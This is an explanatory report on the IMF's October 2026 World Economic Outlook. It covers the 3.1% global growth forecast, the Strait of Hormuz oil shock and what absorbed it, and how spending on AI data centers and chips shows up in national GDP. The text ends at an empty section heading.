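# The IMF's October 2026 Outlook: AI Investment, the Energy Shock and Global Growth near 3%

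## What did the IMF forecast in October 2026?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is an organization of 191 member countries that lends to governments in financial trouble and monitors the world economy. Its staff publish forecasts for the world and most countries in the World Economic Outlook (WEO) every April and October, and update the main figures in January and July. They released the October *World Economic Outlook* (2026), titled "Resilience Under Strain, Urgent Choices", on October 13 in Bangkok, where the IMF and World Bank held their annual meetings that year.

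IMF staff expected the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, and by 3.4% in 2027. War in the Middle East and heavy AI investment shaped these figures. The war broke out at the end of February 2026 and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, which drove up the prices of oil, gas and fuel. Over the same months, companies spent heavily on the data centers, chips, servers, networks and power equipment that they use to train and run AI. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that, according to the IMF, gains in the economies that the AI boom lifted offset losses in those that the war hurt.

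IMF staff made the forecast. The Executive Directors, who represent the member countries, discussed the report on September 28 and commented on it, but the IMF notes that it does not necessarily reflect their views or their governments'.

### What the growth rate measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Nominal GDP measures that value at that year's prices, so it rises when either output or prices rise. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes. Suppose a country produces only servers, and sells 100 of them for $10,000 each one year and 103 for $11,000 each the next. Its nominal GDP has grown by about 13% and its real GDP by 3%. All the growth rates above are for real GDP.

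Economists measure the difference between two rates in percentage points. A slowdown from 3.5% to 3.1% is a fall of 0.4 percentage points. (It is also a fall of about 11% in the growth rate itself, which is why the two units are worth keeping apart.)

The IMF's headline forecast of 3.1% world growth is an average of all countries' growth rates, weighted by GDP at purchasing power parity. This method values the same haircut or bag of rice equally wherever people buy it. Haircuts and rice are cheaper in India than in the United States, so India's economy is larger relative to the American one than it would be if GDP were converted into dollars at market exchange rates. Poorer countries tend to grow faster, and giving them more weight raises the world average. The October report also has a separate table that uses market-exchange-rate weights.

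A rough calculation shows how much the choice of weights changes the global forecast. The Associated Press' *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports that the staff forecast 2026 growth of 2.1% for the advanced economies and 3.7% for emerging market and developing economies. Weights of 40% and 60% reproduce the headline global figure (0.4 × 2.1 + 0.6 × 3.7 = 3.06). Swapping the weights, which brings them closer to the two groups' shares at market exchange rates, lowers the average to about 2.7%.

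Growth of 3.1% is slow for the world, though it would be a good year for a rich country. World growth averaged 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, even with the financial crisis of 2008–09, according to the April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The gap of 0.6 percentage points matters over time because growth compounds. An economy growing at 3.7% a year doubles in about 19 years, while one growing at 3.1% takes almost 23.

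### Five forecasts for one year

Between October 2025 and October 2026, the IMF published five forecasts for growth in 2026. They ranged from 3.0% to 3.3%, but the reasons behind them changed almost completely.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) focused on tariffs and projected that global growth would slow from 3.3% in 2024 to 3.2% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026. Firms had rushed goods across borders in early 2025 to get ahead of higher tariffs, and that temporary support for growth was fading as the world adjusted to more protectionism. Axios' *The global economy is still on a path to slower growth* (2025) quoted Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, who wrote that the tariff shock was "further dimming already lackluster growth prospects". It also reported that the IMF doubted whether the AI boom could make up for the damage from tariffs in the near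 term.

Three months later, the IMF's January *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) raised the forecast to 3.3%. It credited surging investment in technology, including AI, along with government spending and tax cuts, lower interest rates, easy financial conditions and private firms' ability to adapt. Trade tensions had also eased after China and the United States agreed a truce that cut some tariffs for a year. Technology investment in the United States was growing at its fastest pace since 2001, according to Business Report's *Why the IMF is upgrading its global economic forecast for 2026* (2026).

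In April, after the war began, IMF staff cut the 2026 growth forecast by 0.2 percentage points, back to 3.1%. The IMF reported that under pre-war assumptions the forecast would have risen to 3.4%, because recent data had been strong and tariff rates had fallen. The war therefore lowered the forecast by 0.3 points, more than the published cut.

In July the IMF cut its forecast for world growth in 2026 again, to 3.0%. The July *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) attributed the slowdown to the war, partly offset by faster growth in the technology industry. IMF staff now thought the strait would stay closed for longer than they had expected in April, and they cut the 2026 forecast for the Middle East and Central Asia by 1.2 percentage points. They raised the world forecast for 2027 from 3.2% to 3.4%, since a deeper fall leaves more room for a rebound, so growth over the two years together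 hardly changed.

In October the IMF raised its forecast back to 3.1%, this time largely because of AI. Reuters correspondent Lawder (2026) reported in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that strong investment in AI infrastructure led the staff to raise their forecasts for advanced economies that build AI platforms and, above all, for countries that supply the hardware. The group figures fit this account. Since July, the forecast for advanced economies had risen from 1.7% to 2.1%, while the forecast for emerging and developing economies had slipped from 3.8% to 3.7%. With weights of 40% and 60%, the first change adds 0.16 points to world growth and the second subtracts 0.06, which gives the 0.1-point increase the IMF announced. The 2026 forecast for the United States, the largest builder of AI data centers, stayed at 2.3%, so the upgrade came from other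 advanced economies.

### What has to hold for the forecast to hold

The 3.1% is a baseline, a central forecast that depends on stated assumptions. Some of these are conventions that the staff adopt in every edition, not predictions. The staff assume that governments' established policies will stay in place and that real exchange rates (exchange rates adjusted for differences in inflation) will stay at a recent average, in this case that of August 2026. The policy convention keeps the staff from guessing what a government will do next, and it means that the baseline leaves out any tariff or tax that a government has not yet adopted.

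The energy assumptions matter more. In October the staff assumed that oil would average $95.74 a barrel in 2026, about 41% more than in 2025, and $87.39 in 2027. They also assumed that the Strait of Hormuz would reopen in March 2027 and that conditions would be broadly back to their pre-war state by October 2027, Xinhua reported. In April the staff had expected the disruption to fade by the middle of 2026, but were unsure enough about the war to call their projections a "reference forecast" rather than a "baseline".

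| Edition in 2026 | World growth forecast for 2026 | Average oil price assumed for 2026 | Assumption about the Strait of Hormuz |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3.1% | $82 | Disruption fades by mid-2026 |
| July | 3.0% | $89 | Reopening begins in mid-July 2026, near normal by March 2027 |
| October | 3.1% | $95.74 | Reopening in March 2027, near normal by October 2027 |

Between April and October, the IMF staff raised their assumed oil price by 17% and delayed the expected return to normal by more than a year, yet their forecast for world growth was 3.1% in both months. In April they had also worked out an adverse scenario in which oil cost $100 a barrel and growth fell to 2.5%. By October their central assumption for oil was within $5 of that price. The two growth figures are not strictly comparable, because the scenario depended on more than the price of oil. Still, the world economy proved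 sturdier than the staff had expected in the spring, partly because the energy market adjusted. At the October press briefing, the staff estimated that rerouted supplies, extra production elsewhere and the use of stored oil had kept growth from falling to 2.5%, according to a report by the Thai news site ThaiPublica (2026).

The baseline also assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, the Associated Press reported. In January, IMF staff had likewise predicted that momentum in high-tech sectors would slow, but by July they reported that the technology cycle had sped up. They again assumed a slowdown in July and added no separate boost to productivity growth. The IMF's forecasts for 2026 therefore included AI mainly as a source of spending, with little allowance for gains in worker productivity. The forecast would be too low if the boom kept accelerating and too high if it stopped abruptly.

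### How much of the year the IMF already knew

A forecast for 2026 published in October 2026 partly describes what has already happened. By then, most large economies have published GDP figures for the first half of the year, and monthly data on trade, factory output and employment cover part of the third quarter.

The first half of the year also affects annual growth more than the second half does. Annual growth compares average output over four quarters with the average over the previous four. Suppose first-quarter growth is 1 percentage point faster than expected at an annualized rate, meaning the rate if that quarter's pace lasted a full year. Output in that quarter is then about 0.25% higher than forecast. If the economy grows as expected from there, output stays about 0.25% higher in all four quarters, and growth for the year is about 0.25 percentage points higher. The same surprise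 in the fourth quarter raises output in only that quarter and adds about 0.06 points. Surprises in the first two quarters together carry about 70% of the weight, and those quarters are over by October.

World output grew at an annualized 3.0% in the first quarter of 2026, the IMF reported, above the 2.7% its staff had forecast in April. On the arithmetic above, that difference alone added almost 0.1 percentage points to growth for the year. Activity in the first half also beat expectations despite the war, according to *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026), an article about the October report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

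The IMF's October forecasts for the current year have been less accurate than one might expect. The table below compares the forecast in each October edition since 2017 with a later IMF figure for the same year. The later figures up to 2024 are from the statistical appendix to the October 2025 edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, and the 2025 figure is from the October 2026 edition.

| Year | Forecast in October of that year | Later IMF figure | Difference in percentage points |
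|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.6% | 3.8% | +0.2 |
| 2018 | 3.7% | 3.6% | −0.1 |
| 2019 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.0 |
| 2020 | −4.4% | −2.7% | +1.7 |
| 2021 | 5.9% | 6.6% | +0.7 |
| 2022 | 3.2% | 3.8% | +0.6 |
| 2023 | 3.0% | 3.5% | +0.5 |
| 2024 | 3.2% | 3.3% | +0.1 |
| 2025 | 3.2% | 3.5% | +0.3 |

The median error is 0.3 points. Seven of the nine forecasts were too low and only one was too high. The largest error was for 2020, when the pandemic made any forecast very uncertain, but the IMF's forecasts were also too low by half a point or more in each of the next three years.

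Some of the error comes from later revisions rather than bad forecasting. Statistical offices revise their figures for years, and the IMF updates the weights it gives to countries. In October 2025, for example, the staff forecast growth of 3.2% for that year. The IMF put it at 3.3% in January 2026 and at 3.5% by October 2026, so most of the miss appeared after the year had ended.

The 3.1% forecast for 2026 could easily move by a few tenths of a point in the same way, more likely up than down if the pattern of recent years holds. The 0.1-point upgrade from July's 3.0% is only a third of the median miss, so it is better evidence of how IMF staff weighed the war against the AI boom than of a measurable pickup in global growth.

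## How large was the energy shock, and what absorbed it?

The war began on February 28, 2026, and soon closed the Strait of Hormuz to most tankers. About a quarter of the world's seaborne oil had passed through the strait. That was some 20 million barrels a day of crude oil and refined fuels, or a fifth of world consumption, according to IPS's *The Oil Market Absorbed the War Shock, but Buffers Are Running Low* (2026), a reprint of an IMF analysis. Qatar, one of the largest exporters of liquefied natural gas, has no other sea route for its cargoes. The fighting also seriously damaged production facilities in the region, according to the IMF's April 2026 report.

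Gulf producers filled their storage tanks with oil they could not ship, and cut output. World oil supply fell by 10.1 million barrels a day in March, to 97 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA* (2026), which takes its figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an organization of mostly oil-importing countries. Supply fell again in April, to 95.1 million. By then the Gulf countries that depend on the Strait of Hormuz were producing 14.4 million barrels a day less than before the war, according to Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Oil Demand to Fall 420,000 Barrels in 2026, says IEA*. The World Bank's *Strait of Hormuz disruption sends oil prices surging* calls this the largest oil market shock in history. By the end of May the shortfall had passed 1.1 billion barrels of crude, about ten days of normal consumption. The oil crisis of 1973, the Iran–Iraq War and the Gulf War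 had each caused a smaller shortfall at the same stage.

Prices rose less than these volumes might suggest. Crude spiked when the war began, then settled between $90 and $100 a barrel. In April, talks between the United States and Iran failed to produce a lasting ceasefire, and the United States began a naval blockade of the strait, according to The National's *IMF lowers Middle East growth forecast over Iran war shock* (2026). A framework agreement between the two countries later brought prices down sharply. The United States temporarily lifted restrictions on Iranian exports and helped protect other ships, and trapped tankers rushed out. Gulf oil exports rose by 6.5 million barrels a day in June to 16.1 million, compared with 24 million before the war, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for July. North Sea crude was then trading at $77.

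The relief ended when fighting escalated on July 7 and 8. Al-Monitor's *Oil prices climb to $85 as US-Iran attacks intensify, Hormuz traffic stalls* (2026) put Brent, the international crude benchmark, at about $85 one day that month, and by July 24 it was above $100. The agreement expired in August, and Iran's oil exports fell 97% from their peak under it, as Gnana (2026) reported in *Oil surges nearly 3 per cent as US tightens pressure on Iran*. On September 9, Brent passed $100 for the first time since July, according to Munroe and Mukherjee's *Brent crude rises above $100 a barrel as Middle East conflict intensifies* (2026).

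### How dearer energy slows growth

The energy shock first hurts importing countries by raising their import bills. The IMF assumes oil costs about $28 a barrel more in 2026 than in 2025, which would add about $10 billion to the year's bill for a country that imports a million barrels a day. Buyers pay for most oil in dollars, so if the strain weakens the country's currency, the bill rises further in local money.

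Higher energy prices move income from importing countries to exporting ones, so the world as a whole does not lose this money. It still loses output, because importers cut their spending at once while exporters usually save part of a windfall. In 2026 many of the usual exporters could not ship their oil, so they missed much of the windfall. Producers outside the Gulf did better. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that oil shocks still hurt the United States, but rising domestic production has made it less prone to recession than in the 1970s, according to The National's *Global oil inventories will slump to five year low, IMF says* (2026).

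The shock lowers households' real income, meaning what their income can buy. Suppose a family spends 5% of its income on fuel and heating, and those prices rise by 40%. If it still has to drive to work and heat the house, it will spend another 2% of its income on energy, and it will eat out less or put off buying a car. The businesses that lose those sales then have less to spend. Some governments protected households with price caps, subsidies and tax rebates, which moved part of the cost to public budgets.

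Firms face higher costs for transport, heat and raw materials, so they must raise prices, accept lower profits or produce less. Diesel and jet fuel were especially scarce because the Gulf refines about 10% of the world's supply. In June, refineries worldwide were still processing 6 million fewer barrels a day than a year earlier, according to IEA figures reported by S&P Global. Airlines and makers of petrochemicals, the raw materials for plastics, were among the hardest hit in the spring.

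Interest rates spread the damage to businesses that use little energy. In August, IMF Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva warned that another rise in oil prices could fuel inflation and force central banks to keep monetary policy tight, which would raise the cost of servicing debt and slow economic activity, Outlook Business reported. This effect can outlast the rise in oil prices. In October the IMF forecast that world inflation would rise from 4.1% in 2025 to 4.7% in 2026. It did not expect core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to return to 2% in the United States and the euro area until mid-2028, Xinhua reported.

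### Most of the potential loss did not happen

IMF staff estimated that closing the strait would have cut world growth in 2026 by 0.9 percentage points if energy markets had not adjusted. The loss was about 0.3 points, according to Xinhua, because oil was rerouted, production rose elsewhere, stored oil was used, and the economy needs less oil than it once did.

At the Bangkok press briefing, Silvana Tenreyro, the IMF's chief economist by October, put the same estimate in terms of growth, saying the world had avoided a slowdown to 2.5%, ThaiPublica reported. That is 0.6 points below the forecast, the difference between the potential loss of 0.9 points and the remaining loss of 0.3. Adding the remaining loss back to the forecast implies growth of about 3.4% had the strait been open.

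That matches the 3.4% the staff would have forecast in April under pre-war assumptions. The match is weaker support than it looks because AI investment and other conditions changed between April and October, every figure is rounded to a tenth of a point, and the war did harm beyond the closure of the strait.

Xinhua does not explain how the staff made the estimate. Any such calculation requires a guess about how high oil prices would have gone under conditions that did not occur. The IMF put the gap between oil demand and supply in March to May at about 4 million barrels a day, almost 4% of world consumption, and stored oil filled nearly all of it. As a rough example, suppose that nobody had released any stocks, and that a 10% price rise cuts consumption by 1% within a few months. Closing the gap would then have taken a further price rise of almost 40%, from $95 to about $130. If consumers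 responded twice as strongly, the price would have reached only about $113. The 0.9-point figure is therefore less certain than the 0.3-point figure, which the staff could check against forecasts from before the war.

AI investment is not one of these adjustments, because it supplied no oil and is already part of the 3.1% forecast and of both hypothetical growth rates, 2.5% and 3.4%. In August, Georgieva credited the release of oil and gas reserves and extra supply from outside the Gulf with softening the energy shock, and described the AI boom as a separate tailwind. Headlines and summaries often merge the two. Engineering News' *IMF lowers 2026 global growth forecast to 3%, sees rebound in 2027* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that demand for AI and other technologies was helping to offset the sharp drop in energy supplies. That is a fair description of total growth, since AI spending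 raised output in some places while expensive energy lowered it in others. But crediting AI with preventing the whole of a deeper slowdown wrongly includes the 0.6 points that came from the energy market, so AI's own contribution needs a separate estimate. AI spending raises growth but, as Tenreyro noted, it also adds to inflation, as the energy shock does.

### Where the missing oil came from

Just before the war, producers were supplying about 2 million barrels a day more than consumers used, so the first supply losses only removed this surplus. Five other factors then reduced the shock's impact, and some can last longer than others.

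**Rerouted Gulf oil.** Saudi Arabia sent crude by pipeline to the Red Sea port of Yanbu, and the United Arab Emirates pushed exports from Fujairah, a port outside the strait, close to capacity. Pipelines carried an estimated 7.9 million barrels a day in June, S&P Global reported. Before the war, the Gulf exported about 24 million barrels a day, of which 20 million went through the strait, so about 4 million already took other routes. On these figures, rerouting added roughly 4 million barrels a day, replacing a fifth of the blocked flow. Exporters can keep using these routes as long as the routes are not attacked, but they cannot send much more oil through them without new pipelines and terminals.

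**Production elsewhere.** From March to May, producers outside the Gulf pumped nearly 2 million barrels a day more than in 2025. The United States added the most, and Venezuela, Guyana and Russia also raised output. The IEA expected countries outside OPEC+, the alliance of major oil exporters that includes Russia and Venezuela, to add 2.2 million barrels a day in 2027, up from 0.9 million in 2026.

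**Inventories.** Oil companies, refiners and governments drew down their stocks, including commercial stocks in China and governments' emergency reserves. IEA member countries committed 400 million barrels and had released 290 million by July 21, S&P Global reported. The remaining 110 million barrels would cover a gap of 4 million barrels a day for about four weeks.

Of the buffers that absorbed the shock, oil stocks are the most clearly limited. Trouble would start well before the tanks were empty, because pipelines, refineries and terminals need a minimum amount of oil in them to work. The IMF warned in July that stocks were nearing multiyear lows and that prices could jump if supply problems continued or buyers began to hoard. Even owners with plenty of oil might stop selling if they thought the shortage was permanent, and governments rushing to refill their reserves would add to demand.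 In October, Georgieva said that energy reserves were being depleted (Nordqvist, 2026, *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock*). The northern winter was approaching, and the IMF saw extreme weather linked to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean, as a further risk to commodity supplies.

Higher prices led consumers to use less oil and pushed power producers to switch to coal and renewables, especially in Asia. Drivers had fewer alternatives, and fuel price caps and subsidies gave them less incentive to look for any. In May, the IEA expected world oil use in 2026 to be 1.3 million barrels a day lower than it had forecast before the war.

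Some of this saving reduces output. A power station that burns coal instead of oil still produces electricity, but an airline that cancels flights because of the price of jet fuel produces less. Cuts like the airline's help balance the oil market, but they do so through the lost output that the IMF's estimate is meant to measure.

Economists disagree about how much of the gap lower demand closed. According to the IMF analysis that IPS reprinted, it closed most of the gap in the spring. CaixaBank Research's *The new (im)balances in the oil market* finds that consumption barely fell, from about 104 million barrels a day in 2025 to 103 million in March and April. It estimates the gap at more than 8 million barrels a day, twice the IMF's figure, and attributes most of the relief to inventories. The two estimates cover slightly different months, which explains part of the difference. Data on stocks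 fit the IMF's account somewhat better. Onshore stocks fell by 2.9 million barrels a day over the first four months of the war, according to the IEA, though this figure excludes oil on tankers and includes June, when exports recovered.

What absorbed the shock matters for 2027, because lower oil use can continue for years but stocks run out. Some of the saving may last. China cut its crude imports and refinery output sharply in 2026. *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount* (Pan, 2026) reports that a think tank at the state oil company CNOOC expects imports to rebound in 2027 but stay below the 2025 record. The think tank also suggested that Chinese oil demand may already have peaked. Quick savings are harder to repeat. A haulage firm, for example, can plan better routes within a week, but to save more fuel after that it needs new trucks. Tenreyro said in October that efficiency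 gains, like oil stocks, were starting to reach their limits.

**Less oil per unit of output.** Oil intensity, the amount of oil an economy uses to produce a given amount of real GDP, has fallen over decades as engines became more efficient, power stations moved to other fuels and services grew faster than heavy industry. If a country spends 3% of its GDP on oil and keeps using the same amount, a 41% price rise costs it about 1.2% of GDP. If it spends 6%, the same rise costs about 2.5%. Low oil intensity limited the damage from the first day of the war. Unlike a stockpile, it cannot run out, but it also gives governments nothing extra to release in an emergency.

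### How the year compares with April's scenarios

In April, IMF staff published two more pessimistic scenarios alongside their reference forecast. The table compares all three with the October forecast. The April figures come from the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026) and the foreword to that month's outlook.

| Projection for 2026 | Main assumptions | World growth | World inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
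| April, reference | Short war; energy prices up 19% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| April, adverse | Longer disruption, dearer energy, higher inflation expectations and tighter financial conditions | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| April, severe | Energy disruption into 2027, inflation expectations out of control, tighter financial conditions | About 2% | Near 6% |
| October, baseline | Oil up 41%; strait reopens in March 2027 | 3.1% | 4.7% |

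The energy shock was much closer to the adverse and severe scenarios than to the reference forecast. Oil prices came near those in the adverse scenario, and the disruption was expected to last into 2027, as in the severe scenario. Growth still matched the reference forecast, and inflation was only about a third of the way from the reference forecast to the adverse scenario.

In both of the more pessimistic scenarios, people also came to expect higher inflation, and credit became more expensive or harder to get. The IMF had listed both effects, along with commodity prices, as ways the war could hurt growth. Inflation of 4.7% suggests that expectations did not worsen as much as in the adverse scenario. AI investment was also stronger than IMF staff had expected in the spring.

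April's adverse scenario and Tenreyro's October statement both give a growth figure of 2.5%, but they are different estimates. The April forecast assumed oil at $100 and tighter credit. Tenreyro's figure is for the actual economy of 2026, including the AI boom, had energy markets not adjusted. The gap between April's reference and adverse forecasts also happens to be 0.6 points, but this does not confirm the October estimate that adjustment in energy markets prevented a 0.6-point loss of growth.

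### The strait since October

Oil prices headed for a sharp monthly rise in October after strikes around the Strait of Hormuz and an American threat to hit Iran, as Cabral (2026) reported in *Oil prices set for sharp monthly rise on Hormuz strikes*. Prices fell in November and rose again at the start of December, when five tankers struck mines in the strait within days. Brent was about $95 on December 2, according to AsiaOne's *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026).

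More oil was leaving the Gulf than one might expect from that price. Pan reported that Gulf exports in November were more than 80% of their pre-war level, slightly below October, according to preliminary tanker-tracking data. Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026) described Gulf shipping as largely recovered. Analysts at the Dutch bank ING thought prices were unlikely to go much higher and expected a growing oil surplus in 2027.

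This is better than the IMF's baseline, in which the strait does not reopen until March 2027. If exports hold up, the energy shock should reduce growth in 2027 by less than the staff assumed. The improvement comes too late to make much difference in 2026, and Brent in early December was still close to the average price the staff had assumed for the year.

Full recovery would be slow even if the attacks stopped. According to industry estimates in July, a significant share of the lost flows would take two to three months to return after a full reopening. Some wells may never regain their former output, particularly where owners cannot raise the money to restart them. Because the world has used so much of its stored oil, a second closure in 2027 would probably push prices up faster than the first did. Amrita Sen, founder of the consultancy Energy Aspects, expects the state oil companies of Saudi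 Arabia and Abu Dhabi to prepare for that risk by storing more of their oil outside the Gulf, near their main customers.

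## How does spending on data centers and chips become economic growth?

Expensive energy slowed the world economy in 2026, but technology companies supported growth by ordering chips, machines and buildings. Each order raises GDP where people do the work, which is often far from the data center.

### What the money buys, and who spends it

An AI data center is a building full of servers, the computers that train AI models and answer users' requests. The servers contain specialized processors and fast memory chips, and high-speed networks link thousands of servers so they can work on one task. Most of the other equipment brings in electricity or carries away heat.

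Computing hardware makes up most of the cost of a data center. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, estimates that a data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). Of this, $30 billion pays for servers, chips and networks, and the other $14 billion pays for electrical and cooling equipment, the building, construction workers and land.

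Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google drive most of the demand for data centers, but many other firms help build and equip them. Aykut, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe this supply chain in *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*. Developers such as Equinix buy land, secure power permits and put up buildings, which they often lease to the cloud companies. Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC supply the processors, Foxconn and Dell make servers, and Schneider Electric and Vertiv sell power and cooling systems. In China, domestic technology firms and state-owned telecom operators build most of the data centers.

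Public companies report their capital spending, the money they put into long-lasting assets such as buildings and equipment. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together spent just over $200 billion in 2024 (Goldman, Fortune, 2026) and about $410 billion in 2025 (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, Tom's Hardware, 2026). The table shows their spending plans for 2026 as of the end of October (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, 2026).

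| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| **These four together** | **up to $740 billion** |
| SpaceX, which includes the AI company xAI | up to $88 billion |

The four-company total is about 80% higher than in 2025. In February, the same companies planned to spend a little over $630 billion (Fortune, 2026), so they have added roughly $110 billion in under nine months.

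Some of this money has little to do with AI. When Amazon announced its plans in February, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, cited demand for existing services, robotics and satellites as well as AI and chips, Quartz reported. S&P Global (2026) said "much of" the spending planned by Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft would go to technical infrastructure, including AI data centers. The totals also include what American companies build abroad, which does not count as investment in the United States, but leave out spending by Chinese companies, independent developers and the utilities that build power lines to new sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a narrower measure, spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking, which reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from an earlier 0.7%.

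### Why imported servers add little to the buyer's GDP

Statisticians can calculate a country's GDP by adding up spending on what it produces:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is consumer spending, I is investment (including home building), G is government spending on goods and services, X is exports and M is imports. A company's new servers, data center buildings and software count as investment.

The formula subtracts imports because C, I and G include everything residents buy, wherever it comes from, while GDP measures only what the country produces. When a US company installs an imported server, investment and imports both rise by the price of the server, so GDP doesn't change.

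Suppose a US firm spends $100 on servers, of which $70 pays for hardware from Taiwan and $30 for American design, software and installation. The Taiwanese manufacturer bought $25 of Korean memory chips for that hardware.

| Economy | Investment | Exports | Imports | Change in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +$100 | – | $70 | +$30 |
| Taiwan | – | +$70 | $25 | +$45 |
| Korea | – | +$25 | – | +$25 |
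| World | +$100 | +$95 | $95 | +$100 |

Each economy's GDP rises by its value added, which is the value of what it produces minus the inputs it bought from others. For the world as a whole, exports and imports cancel, and GDP rises by the full $100. Real supply chains are longer, since Korean memory makers also import materials, but this only divides the $100 among more countries without changing the total.

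The example helps explain why the IMF's October upgrades went mainly to hardware suppliers and not to the United States.

Subtracting imports when calculating GDP does not by itself mean that they slowed growth. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), an article in a Russian business daily, reports an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026, and concludes that AI spending is holding the American economy back. That conclusion takes account of the imports (the $70 in the table) but not the investment (the $100 beside it). Imports would have held growth back only if American buyers would otherwise have bought similar equipment from American factories, and few US factories make it.

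US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that growth in computer and software investment added about as much to GDP growth that quarter as growth in computer and semiconductor imports subtracted.

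Chinn's comparison is a rough guide to AI's direct effect. It includes all software, much of which is unrelated to AI, and leaves out data center buildings and power stations, which American workers build. Some of the imports may have gone into warehouses. Kommersant links the surge in imports to a 15% tariff on polysilicon products, due on December 4, which gave companies a reason to buy early. Goods in storage count as inventory investment, which Chinn left out of the investment side of his comparison. According to his co-author James Hamilton's October post on Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), inventories made the biggest difference between the second and third quarters.

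### Growth needs spending to keep rising

Investment adds to GDP growth only when it increases. If the firm in the example buys another $100 of servers next year, world GDP will again be $100 higher than without the purchase. But the purchase will add nothing to that year's growth rate, because the previous year's GDP already included an equal purchase.

The four companies' capital spending rose by about $200 billion in 2025, and their plans imply a rise of up to $330 billion in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. Even if the four companies accounted for all of that, their spending would rise by only about $260 billion from the 2026 plans. AI investment could therefore set another record in 2027 and still add less to growth than it did in 2026.

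Higher prices also account for some of the increase in spending. Computer prices fell for decades before the AI boom, but they rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026). Real GDP excludes price increases, so this part of the extra spending raises suppliers' income without adding to growth.

### How the spending spreads

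The people and firms that earn money from AI investment spend part of it, which creates work for others. An electrician who wires a data center might use the extra pay to fix a roof, and the roofer then has more to spend. If everyone along this chain spends a third of their extra income on American goods and services, the $30 that the servers added to US GDP grows to $45 (30 + 10 + 3.3 + …). Economists call the ratio of the total increase to the initial one the multiplier, which is 1.5 here. Taxes, savings and purchases from abroad make it smaller.

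Construction contributes more to this process than servers do, because more of the money goes to US suppliers. If 70% of the hardware in Epoch AI's typical data center came from abroad, as in the example, $21 billion of the $44 billion would go to foreign suppliers. The remaining $23 billion is just over half of the cost, compared with 30% for servers alone. The share that reaches US GDP is somewhat lower, because developers also import some electrical equipment and GDP counts only what is produced, which excludes land. Chinn likewise expects computer purchases to have a small multiplier, but thinks building data centers and power stations might have a larger one.

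Rising share prices can also add to growth, because households that own shares feel richer and may spend more, even if they never sell. At the start of 2026, American shares were worth 226% of US GDP, up from 132% in 2001, according to the IMF blog article *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (Adrian and Gourinchas, 2026). A 10% rise in share prices would add wealth worth about 23% of GDP. If owners spent two cents of each extra dollar within a year, their spending would rise by almost 0.5% of GDP. The effect on US output would be smaller, since foreigners own some of the shares and Americans would spend some of the money on imports.

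Baker thinks this is already happening. Consumer spending grew at a 3.8% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, while total wages had risen only 0.6% over the previous year after inflation. Baker argues that people are drawing on savings and, more importantly, that richer households are spending more because their shares have gained value. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on comparing two national totals, which cannot show who spent the money or why, and not all of the share gains came from AI.

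Orders also reach companies further up the supply chain. Chipmakers with full order books buy more machinery, some of it from Japan, according to *Asian economies boom on AI-driven data center demand* (Rao, 2026). Higher corporate profits have raised tax receipts in Korea and Taiwan, allowing both governments to spend more. Power equipment makers benefit too. Worldwide orders for gas turbines, which generate electricity, rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Data centers accounted for only part of that increase.

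In January 2026, the IMF described an American boom that helped other countries mainly by increasing demand for their exports. Adrian and Gourinchas wrote that investment in information technology had reached its highest share of US output since 2001, and that Asia's technology exports were benefiting. By August, according to Outlook Business, Georgieva was saying that what had begun as "a US phenomenon" was becoming a growth engine for the world economy as other countries built their own data centers.

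Investment plans support Georgieva's view. Aykut and colleagues report that companies announced more than $320 billion of data center projects outside their home countries in 2025, almost a quarter of all foreign direct investment announced that year. Emerging and developing economies attracted about 40% of the projects. But many will take years to build, and some may never go ahead. Construction so far has been more concentrated, with the United States and China together accounting for 57% of the data centers built since 2024, according to IMF figures in IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026).

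### What AI investment displaces

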